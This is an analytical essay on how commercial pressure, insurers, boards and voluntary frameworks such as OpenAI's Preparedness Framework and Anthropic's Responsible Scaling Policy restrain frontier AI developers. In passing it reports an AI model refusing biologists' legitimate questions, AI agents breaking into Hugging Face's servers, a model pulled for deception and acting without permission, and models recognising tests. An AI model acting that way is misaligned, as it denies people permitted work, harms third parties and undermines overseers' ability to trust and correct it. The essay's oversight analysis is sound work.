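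This protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover an engineer who notices a problem while doing other work, or anyone who goes to a newspaper. Retaliation is also much harder to prove when a company quietly passes someone over for promotion than when it fires them.

### Customers, staff and reputation

The strongest commercial reason for a developer to be careful is that customers want products that work. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises Amodei's view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that avoiding disaster also requires such models. He is at least partly right. A bank won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent might delete them, and a developer that solves this problem will win the bank's business.

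Trout agrees that competition encourages companies to fix frequent faults that harm their customers, such as invented facts. It gives them less reason to prevent rare disasters, because customers can't tell which models are less likely to cause them. Many of the victims would also not be customers, just as Hugging Face was not using the OpenAI agents that broke into its servers. Customers may even object to safeguards that protect other people, as biologists did when Claude Fable 5 refused their questions.

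Much of the knowledge needed to prevent disasters would also help a company's competitors. A developer that funds a basic discovery about controlling AI pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors and the public. Trout argues that companies therefore do too little exploratory safety research, and cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. The survey does not measure how much companies spend on such research.

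Employees can put pressure on their company because competitors are eager to hire them and California does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a rival. A developer with a bad safety record could lose its best researchers. But employees don't always use this power to demand caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which alone had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, removed Altman from that post. More than 700 of the company's staff sided with him and threatened to leave unless the board resigned.

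Bad publicity doesn't necessarily drive customers away either. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, yet thezvi judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the following quarter. Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own that month, so neither company was an obvious alternative for customers who cared about safety. Still, the comparison suggests that many customers chose based on model quality.

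### Insurers, and an accident that hurts everyone

Insurers want to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. They can inspect a company, charge it more for bad practice or refuse to cover it. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains why insurers may care more about safety than the people they insure do. If a homeowner makes a house fire-resistant, the neighbours are safer too, but the homeowner gains nothing from their added safety. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house that becomes safer.

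Insurers currently have little influence over catastrophic AI risks because they hardly cover them. Trout finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit what they pay for any one claim. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers are withdrawing from AI more generally. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed the checks on customers' security that would have let them reduce the risk as well as price it.

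Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research. The proposal is limited because an insurer that can pay only $20 billion has no more reason than a developer to worry about the rest of a $1 trillion loss. Insurance could still help if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent larger ones.

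Nuclear power is the best precedent for companies protecting their shared reputation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American operators realised that one careless plant could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. The insurer bases each operator's premium partly on the inspections. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

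AI companies have a similar shared interest, but each also has a reason to let the others pay for preventing accidents. Suppose five equally large developers would together lose $100 billion in business after an accident. The developer that caused it would lose only $20 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. The nuclear operators created their institute only after an accident had lost them the public's trust, although they already had insurance against claims from the public. They also had a federal regulator that could take away an operator's licence if pressure from the other companies failed.

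## Why people who fear the technology build it

Profit can't fully explain why these companies exist, because some of their founders worried about AI before it made any money. Amodei writes in his November 2026 essay that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and was unsure whether to work in the field at all. He decided to, and his reasons, which many of his colleagues share, amount to an argument with five premises:

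1. Someone will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does.
2. The outcome will be better if a careful company is at the frontier.
3. That company must succeed commercially to stay there.
4. Its presence does not speed up the race by more than its care helps.
5. It would stop if the danger became unacceptable.

Therefore careful people should build it.

Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how people build the technology, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He thinks Anthropic can lower the risk from everyone's models by publishing safety techniques for others to adopt, showing that responsible practices attract good staff, and telling the public enough about the risks to improve oversight. He denies that this strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

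Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, describes the company's thinking less kindly. According to Nolan, he said that Anthropic's staff want to get there first because they believe no rival will be as responsible. A company can set an example from second place, but the aim Coxon describes requires it to come first.

### Who else would build it

In February 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. If one of them closed, the others would probably hire its staff and take over its customers, so each company is right to think that leaving would not stop the technology.

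The premise is much weaker if the American companies all stop together, because the next builder would then probably be Chinese and would need time to catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement in the November essay that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Chinese companies might also slow down if they had less to copy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says they have stayed close to American companies through talent, loopholes in American limits on chip exports, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that in September 2026, US agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. If distillation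 matters as much as Anthropic thinks, the American companies are partly creating the competitor they cite as a reason to continue.

*America First*, an openly speculative essay, proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on what the public has already seen from American models. If that dependence is heavy, American companies could slow down together and still keep their lead.

### The argument from China

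Amodei fears a Chinese lead in AI for two reasons. He expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to take risks with alignment that American companies try to avoid. He also thinks that even if those projects kept control of their systems, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic adds that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this limit on their power.

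Some evidence supports the claim about carelessness. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. US government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic would gain from stricter limits on its Chinese rivals, so it has a reason to choose unflattering examples. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, which shows that a Chinese developer can also hold back.

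Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. But they can't safely use the whole lead. If American companies are nine months ahead and slow down by eight, they end up in almost exactly the close race that Anthropic warns about, where companies skip precautions and governments are reluctant to regulate.

In his September essay, Amodei estimates that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of 6 to 12 months over China is too short to provide that time. Anthropic thinks stricter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which might provide a year. Without that longer lead, China would have to slow down too.

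He accepts that pacing AI development worldwide requires China's cooperation, but he also wants to keep advanced chips from China. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering and that a state newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic answers that safety talks work best when America has a large lead. Such a lead may give America more bargaining power, but a government that thinks its rival wants to contain it also has a reason to develop AI faster.

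In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean to be ahead. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and a small advantage on a test doesn't win a war. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese government. Amodei could answer that both outcomes are possible and bad, but if loss of control is more likely, it matters less which country develops the technology first.

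A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought a decisive American advantage was close. Chinese officials make their own version of Amodei's argument. One senior security official wrote in September that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure.

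### Have rivals copied the good practices?

A careful company makes a difference only if controlling advanced AI is hard but possible. If it is easy, careless companies will manage it too, and if it is impossible, the careful company will fail along with the rest. Amodei believes that people can build advanced AI safely. He may be right, but he is taking a lot on trust, because Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

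Amodei's main evidence for the race to the top is his recollection that rivals took more interest in a responsible practice after recruits cited it. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says he has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the press. He doesn't name the practices or companies, so outsiders can't check his account. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits value.

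There is some public evidence for this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024. But the British government was also pressing companies to publish safety policies in 2023, and a non-profit that later became METR had helped develop Anthropic's policy. The later companies may have been responding to governments and researchers as much as to a competitor.

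The best recent case is embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of them, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026). Copying is a likely explanation, because the commitments came close together and concerned the same unusual practice. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators the same access as employees, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

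Companies may copy weaker rules too. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's change didn't necessarily cause Anthropic's, since both companies were under the same commercial pressure. But if Amodei attributes every improvement that spreads to competition, he can't fairly rule it out as a cause of the retreats.

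### Success, and the speed it adds

The need for commercial success is the easiest premise to defend. Training a leading model costs more than charities are likely to give, and recruits and rivals take less notice of a company that has fallen behind. Still, METR and AISI study frontier models without building any, so a researcher who only wants to examine these systems doesn't need to own one. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to lead, since leading also pushes others towards superintelligence.

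Whether Anthropic does more good than harm depends on how much it speeds up other developers. Suppose the chance of disaster would be 20% without Anthropic, and its safety practices cut that to 15%. If the faster race leaves less time for safety work and raises the risk by a third, the chance is back at 20%. Nobody has measured either effect. When Amodei says that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", he is comparing the world with one in which Anthropic never existed, which nobody can observe.

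If an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei estimates, then anyone who has brought dangerous systems forward by that much has greatly increased it. His partial answer is that extra time was less useful in the past. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or agents, and he compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

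That answer works for research on the models themselves. A one-year pause in 2023 would have delayed both today's models and their dangerous successors, so researchers would have had no extra time to study today's models before the successors arrived. But legislators would have had another year to write rules, and hospitals another year to replace old computers.

### A promise that is hard to test

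Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop", but he doesn't say what would convince him. Its leaders can therefore continue without contradicting the promise by saying they still believe that safety is possible, and if they delay a model, they can cite the delay as proof of good faith. The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November to improve security shows that it will make some sacrifice for safety, but giving up the business would be a far larger one.

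Mowshowitz asks why Amodei expects to notice in time that he is wrong. The worry is reasonable because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and Anthropic expects that measuring alignment may become harder. A testable promise would state in advance which results would make the company stop, and would give the decision to someone who owned no shares and could not change the conditions after seeing the results.

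More fundamentally, the promise conflicts with the reason for building. If someone worse will build AI anyway, stopping leaves the frontier to them. The more dangerous the technology looks, the more it seems to matter that a careful company has it, so evidence of danger becomes a reason to carry on. On this reasoning, stopping would make sense only if it persuaded others to stop or gave governments a reason to make them. Commercial success also makes stopping harder, because the company now has investors and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts.

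### The cost of waiting for cures

Amodei also has a reason to build AI that doesn't depend on what rivals do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

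By a rough calculation, delaying AI by a year would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by even 0.4 percentage points. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. With over eight billion people alive, a cut of 0.4 percentage points would save slightly more than 30 million lives on average. Amodei expects that more time would reduce the risk greatly.

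A permanent halt is much harder to justify on the same figures. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, never building it saves about 820 million lives on average. But if AI's cures would save 30 million lives a year, more people than that would die without them after about 27 years, though ordinary medicine or narrower AI tools might find some of the cures. The argument from benefits is therefore a strong objection to giving up AI forever but a weak one to slowing it down. Amodei reaches roughly this conclusion.

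### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders wanted a leading research organisation that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests when human-level AI came within reach. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building such AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. That promise addressed the danger of a race, although OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

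OpenAI also argues for releasing models in steps. In a 2023 essay, Sam Altman said that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand the technology and adapt, and that a company learns from seeing how people use each model. He argued that keeping everything secret until the system is very powerful would instead give society one enormous shock. This argument could justify a release by a developer that is only as careful as average, whereas Anthropic's depends on the company being more careful than others.

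Releasing AI in stages works best when the mistakes are survivable and the stages are far enough apart. People can learn from a wave of phishing messages and change their habits, but they can't use an engineered pandemic as a lesson. Many organisations take years to replace their software, which is hard to sustain if cyber ability is doubling in under five months, as AISI estimated. OpenAI also learned little from releases about the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, because an unreleased model was mostly responsible.

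### If every company reasons this way

OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to Google's lead in AI. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later became one of its harshest critics, started xAI. Each new company increased its founders' influence over the technology but also meant another competitor for the other developers.

Suppose five companies each believe that they are the most careful. At least four are wrong, so they can't justify building AI on those grounds. Each can still point to the other four as proof that someone will build AI anyway. By acting on that belief, each company helps make it true, even if all five are sincere.

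People who accept the argument should therefore want an agreement more than they want to win, because it would remove the reason to race. Amodei does call for coordination, first among democracies and then worldwide. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would also favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would not, that would show that his objection to a pause is not only about China.

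### Leaving, or stopping everyone

Coxon rejects the idea that a company may continue because its rivals will. In his resignation thread, carried by Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he calls entering the final stage of the race an arrogant gamble that a private company should not take on everyone's behalf. He argues that anyone who takes it needs extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He thinks incidents such as the Hugging Face attack have made an agreement among American companies more achievable. But Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes him as saying that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

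Coxon doesn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, though he had worked there for only four months. He fears that people under pressure to race will skip steps in oversight and use excessive fear of OpenAI and China as their excuse. Colleagues who stay can reply that someone less worried may take his place. But he helped make models more capable, so his leaving may slow that work a little, whereas losing a safety researcher could do harm.

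Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI deny that it helps to have careful people build the technology. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding what results, and that a superintelligence made this way would pursue aims nobody chose. They think it would kill everyone no matter how responsible the company that built it was. They want an international halt to development, enforced by controlling the most powerful chips.

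Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. That is a good objection to a halt by America alone, but it doesn't apply to one that also binds China. He can still object to a worldwide halt because compliance would be hard to check, the benefits of AI would be lost, and he believes people can build it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain how a kind of system that nobody has built would behave. But Amodei is proposing to build it, so he has the greater duty to show that he is right. Mowshowitz thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan, even for one that did what people wanted.

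## The rules companies set themselves, and how they changed

In September 2023 Anthropic made a more definite promise than Amodei's "we would stop". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) records a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. OpenAI had already allowed itself to relax its rules if a rival behaved badly. Each company can rewrite its own rules, so their value depends on how precise they are and who can enforce them when a release would make money.

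### How a framework should restrain a company

A frontier safety framework should set limits before a model is ready for release, because a company in a hurry to release a model is a poor judge of whether it is safe. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that a company set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards aren't ready. The company also needs tests that show when a model has crossed a threshold, and someone with the power to refuse a release.

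OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. The framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a much higher minimum than the one in California's SB 53.

Suppose OpenAI has decided that scoring 60% on a set of laboratory questions would suggest High biological ability, and a hypothetical new model called Heron scores 66%. The testers used a version of Heron that almost never refuses to answer. Staff report the score to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can classify Heron as High or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study. A careful study could take a year, so the group would probably have to rely on experts' judgment.

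If the group classifies Heron as High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff list the ways Heron could contribute to such harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that they work. If the group finds that the classifiers miss too many attacks and recommends a two-month delay, the chief executive or a delegate can reject that advice, accept the remaining risk and release Heron anyway. The chief executive also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

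This procedure still has some value. Overruling a written recommendation is harder than ignoring a worry that nobody recorded, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice. But the framework doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The ailabwatch review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the framework clearly better than the 2023 version, but complained that it specifies so little about how sure OpenAI must be of its safeguards that it "isn't much of a commitment".

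The rule for Critical models is stricter, because OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 it had not yet specified them and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Later that month it was still rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The threshold had some effect, since OpenAI paused a significant amount of work on Astra until it could meet a tougher security standard. But OpenAI was still deciding what the threshold required after building a model that might have crossed it, which setting rules in advance should prevent.

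### What OpenAI has changed since August

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework yet, but it has described new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment.

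These practices address a weakness in the 2025 framework. It required safeguards against misbehavior by a model with High hacking ability if OpenAI used the model on a large scale in-house, but it required less during research and testing, when the Hugging Face intrusion happened.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so it matters which document contains a rule. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

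Anthropic has a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who criticised Anthropic's letter to Congress, complained that the framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. If California can enforce only the compliance documents, the companies' more ambitious promises remain voluntary.

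### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's original policy required stricter safeguards for a model that crossed a threshold, and required the company to stop if it didn't have them. Anthropic later dropped the requirement to stop. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief scientist, argued that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

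Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the same reason and adds that a developer would lose its ability to do safety research if it paused. TuttoTech reports two other considerations. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially in biology, which made the thresholds poor red lines. The Trump administration also favoured growth over regulation, so Anthropic could not expect a strict federal law to bind its rivals soon.

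Anthropic concedes that the situation Kaplan described "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose. A promise to pause also matters most when rivals keep developing, because if every company stopped together, Anthropic would lose much less by stopping and would hardly need a promise.

The difficulty of testing is a better reason, because a company that paused whenever it could not rule out danger might stop for months over a harmless model. When Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4, it added stronger protection without waiting for proof, which it could do because the protection already existed. Nobody may yet know how to build adequate safeguards for more capable models, in which case a strict promise could mean stopping for years.

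In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the promise. But he argues that people had relied on it, as a researcher might have done in choosing Anthropic over OpenAI, and that breaking it makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the promise, considers such specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

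Others thought the change mattered less. Arun Sundararajan, who directs a business and technology centre at New York University, called it "more about Anthropic and less about the future of AI" (Eadicicco and Goldman, *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*). He considers AI's existential risks still largely conceptual. But a pause could also have prevented smaller disasters, and TuttoTech reports a worry that risk may now rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

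### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It aims to follow those recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

The difference is large for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it sees or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain. In the policy's example, progress normally multiplies effective computing power by nine in a given period. Doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 in the same period, because two periods' progress would fit into one.

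At that point, Anthropic thinks every developer should have to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not get significant help from its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test its models' alignment and have at least one outside expert review its reports. thezvi points out that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is presumably not safe enough.

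Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal early. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 2027 to match the outsiders it pays to find ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. It built an automated system, compared the results with theirs, and declared the goal complete in October. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, but the company both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic next plans a policy framework on how fast AI development should go.

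The other replacement is a series of risk reports, which Anthropic issues every three to six months. August's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up in all their behaviour. It also includes Claude's review of that assessment. These reports give outsiders detailed arguments to criticise, but none of their findings automatically stops a release.

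Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, and those revisions changed the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. Revisions can correct mistakes, but a threshold loses much of its purpose if the company can move it when a model is close to reaching it.

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the last published version of OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
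|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Ability to help make known or novel chemical and biological weapons, to commit sabotage from a trusted position, or to automate research |
| What follows? | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Anthropic's own planned safeguards and a published account of the risk, with no automatic halt |
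| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto big advances in capability |
| Does it cover internal deployment? | Yes, for large-scale use of models with High hacking ability and for any Critical model | Yes, mainly through monitoring and risk reports |
| Can rivals' behaviour relax it? | Yes, under conditions that include a public announcement | Anthropic follows the stricter recommendations only if rivals do |

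The companies have also borrowed from each other. OpenAI says that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that it drew partly on Meta's framework when setting its criteria for which dangers to track. This is better evidence for Amodei's claim of a race to the top than his own recollections, because it comes from a competitor.

### When a rival lowers its standards

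OpenAI's earlier framework ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The 2025 version lets it release models with High abilities if they have adequate safeguards. Under a new clause, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

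Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause would still require some safeguards, but it lets the least careful company influence how strong everyone else's are. Suppose people could score safeguards out of 100, OpenAI normally required 80, and a rival released a similar model at 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective than the rival, and so could every other company with the same clause. The condition about overall risk might prevent such a large drop, but each company would judge for itself whether it met that condition, and could reason that attackers already had the rival's model.

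Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its advisory group considers the danger that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it has to announce that it has lowered a standard only if it uses the separate clause.

OpenAI's approach is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI can lower its requirements only after a rival has behaved badly, and it must publicly admit doing so, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected that a rival might put it in a difficult position later.

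### Checking whether companies follow their rules

An outside reviewer can judge a published policy by reading it, as ailabwatch did, but needs access to the company's tests and decisions to find out whether the company follows it. thezvi reports that METR questioned the methods in an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. METR's review is a useful check on Anthropic's conclusion, but it doesn't measure how well the company kept its promises.

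OpenAI has given four outside organisations deeper access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

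These assignments focus more on the models and their safeguards than on whether the company follows its framework. An auditor checking compliance would examine, for example, whether OpenAI set each threshold before it saw the test results and how often the chief executive overruled the advisory group. The auditor could then give the company a grade that others could reproduce from the same records.

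### Who controls the board

In principle, a board can replace a chief executive who ignores safety rules. Eadicicco and Goldman report that when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the directors feared he was moving so fast that he might undermine safety. They had the legal power to remove him, but they could not make the staff work for anyone else, and after the staff revolt he was back within four days. The board broke up soon afterwards.

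OpenAI restructured in October 2025. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. The Foundation can appoint the for-profit's directors. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the non-profit's safety committee would also have the right to halt model releases. If the Foundation holds these powers, Eadicicco and Goldman seem to overstate the change when they write that the restructuring freed OpenAI from its non-profit overseer.

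Critics told CalMatters that the business could still end up in charge in practice. The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate before stopping a release. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would have taken $6.5 billion off the Foundation's original stake, money it could otherwise give to charity.

Anthropic relies on a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three. A special share that the founders hold jointly gives them a narrow majority of votes on ordinary matters. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, they keep that majority however many new shares Anthropic issues. Google and Amazon receive non-voting shares. Investors who want faster releases therefore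 can't outvote the founders, but the founders might want them too.

The trust could resist them, since it appoints most of the board. But the founders can dissolve it if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could together neutralise the trust. Each founder also has a stake worth more than $20 billion to protect. The need for unanimity still protects the trust, because any one founder could block its dissolution.

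### Has anyone stopped a profitable release?

The clearest case of a company stopping a release was a management decision. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This shows that internal testing can stop a release. But Altman described the decision as a normal one, because the model would not have been good for users, so the case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

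Holding back such a model would be expensive for Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation* reports that the company has warned investors it may delay training or restrict releases when safety measures are insufficient. That wording leaves the decision open, unlike the company's 2023 promise.

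Neither the OpenAI Foundation's committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have blocked a release that management wanted. Either body may have done so privately, or executives may have dropped plans they expected it to reject. These possibilities give outsiders little reason for confidence, because they cannot tell whether either has happened.

A court could impose a more visible restraint. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).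 OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The court has not yet tested his allegations. Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, when he promised to keep "a close eye" on the company.

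## What companies did when safety and revenue conflicted

A frontier developer can delay a model for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but later that year Dario Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. He gave no safety reason, and other companies were also reportedly struggling to improve on their last models.

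A delay or restriction is good evidence of restraint if it cost the company money, the company wasn't forced into it by the law, a chip shortage or a poor product, and the company didn't drop it as soon as a rival acted. Motives don't matter here, because a delay protects the public just as well if executives ordered it to protect the company's reputation. Meeting these conditions doesn't show that the restraint was sufficient.

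OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019, citing fears of misuse. It had almost no revenue to lose at the time, and the decisions of 2026 involved far more money.

### The months without Mythos

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. In April it gave Mythos Preview to the selected companies in Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. In a reply to critics, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational". He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead, but he gives no figure for lost revenue.

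A shortage of chips could also explain the delay. Anthropic's sales were growing much faster than it had planned for that spring, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by turning some away. thezvi believes that other legitimate considerations forced several of the choices Amodei takes credit for, though he doesn't say that Mythos was one of them. But a shortage wouldn't explain why Anthropic launched the public version with filters so strict that biologists complained.

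Anthropic also kept waiting after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview that spring on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. The delay therefore probably passes the test, although only Anthropic knows how much it cost. The delay also came before the Hugging Face intrusion had alarmed people.

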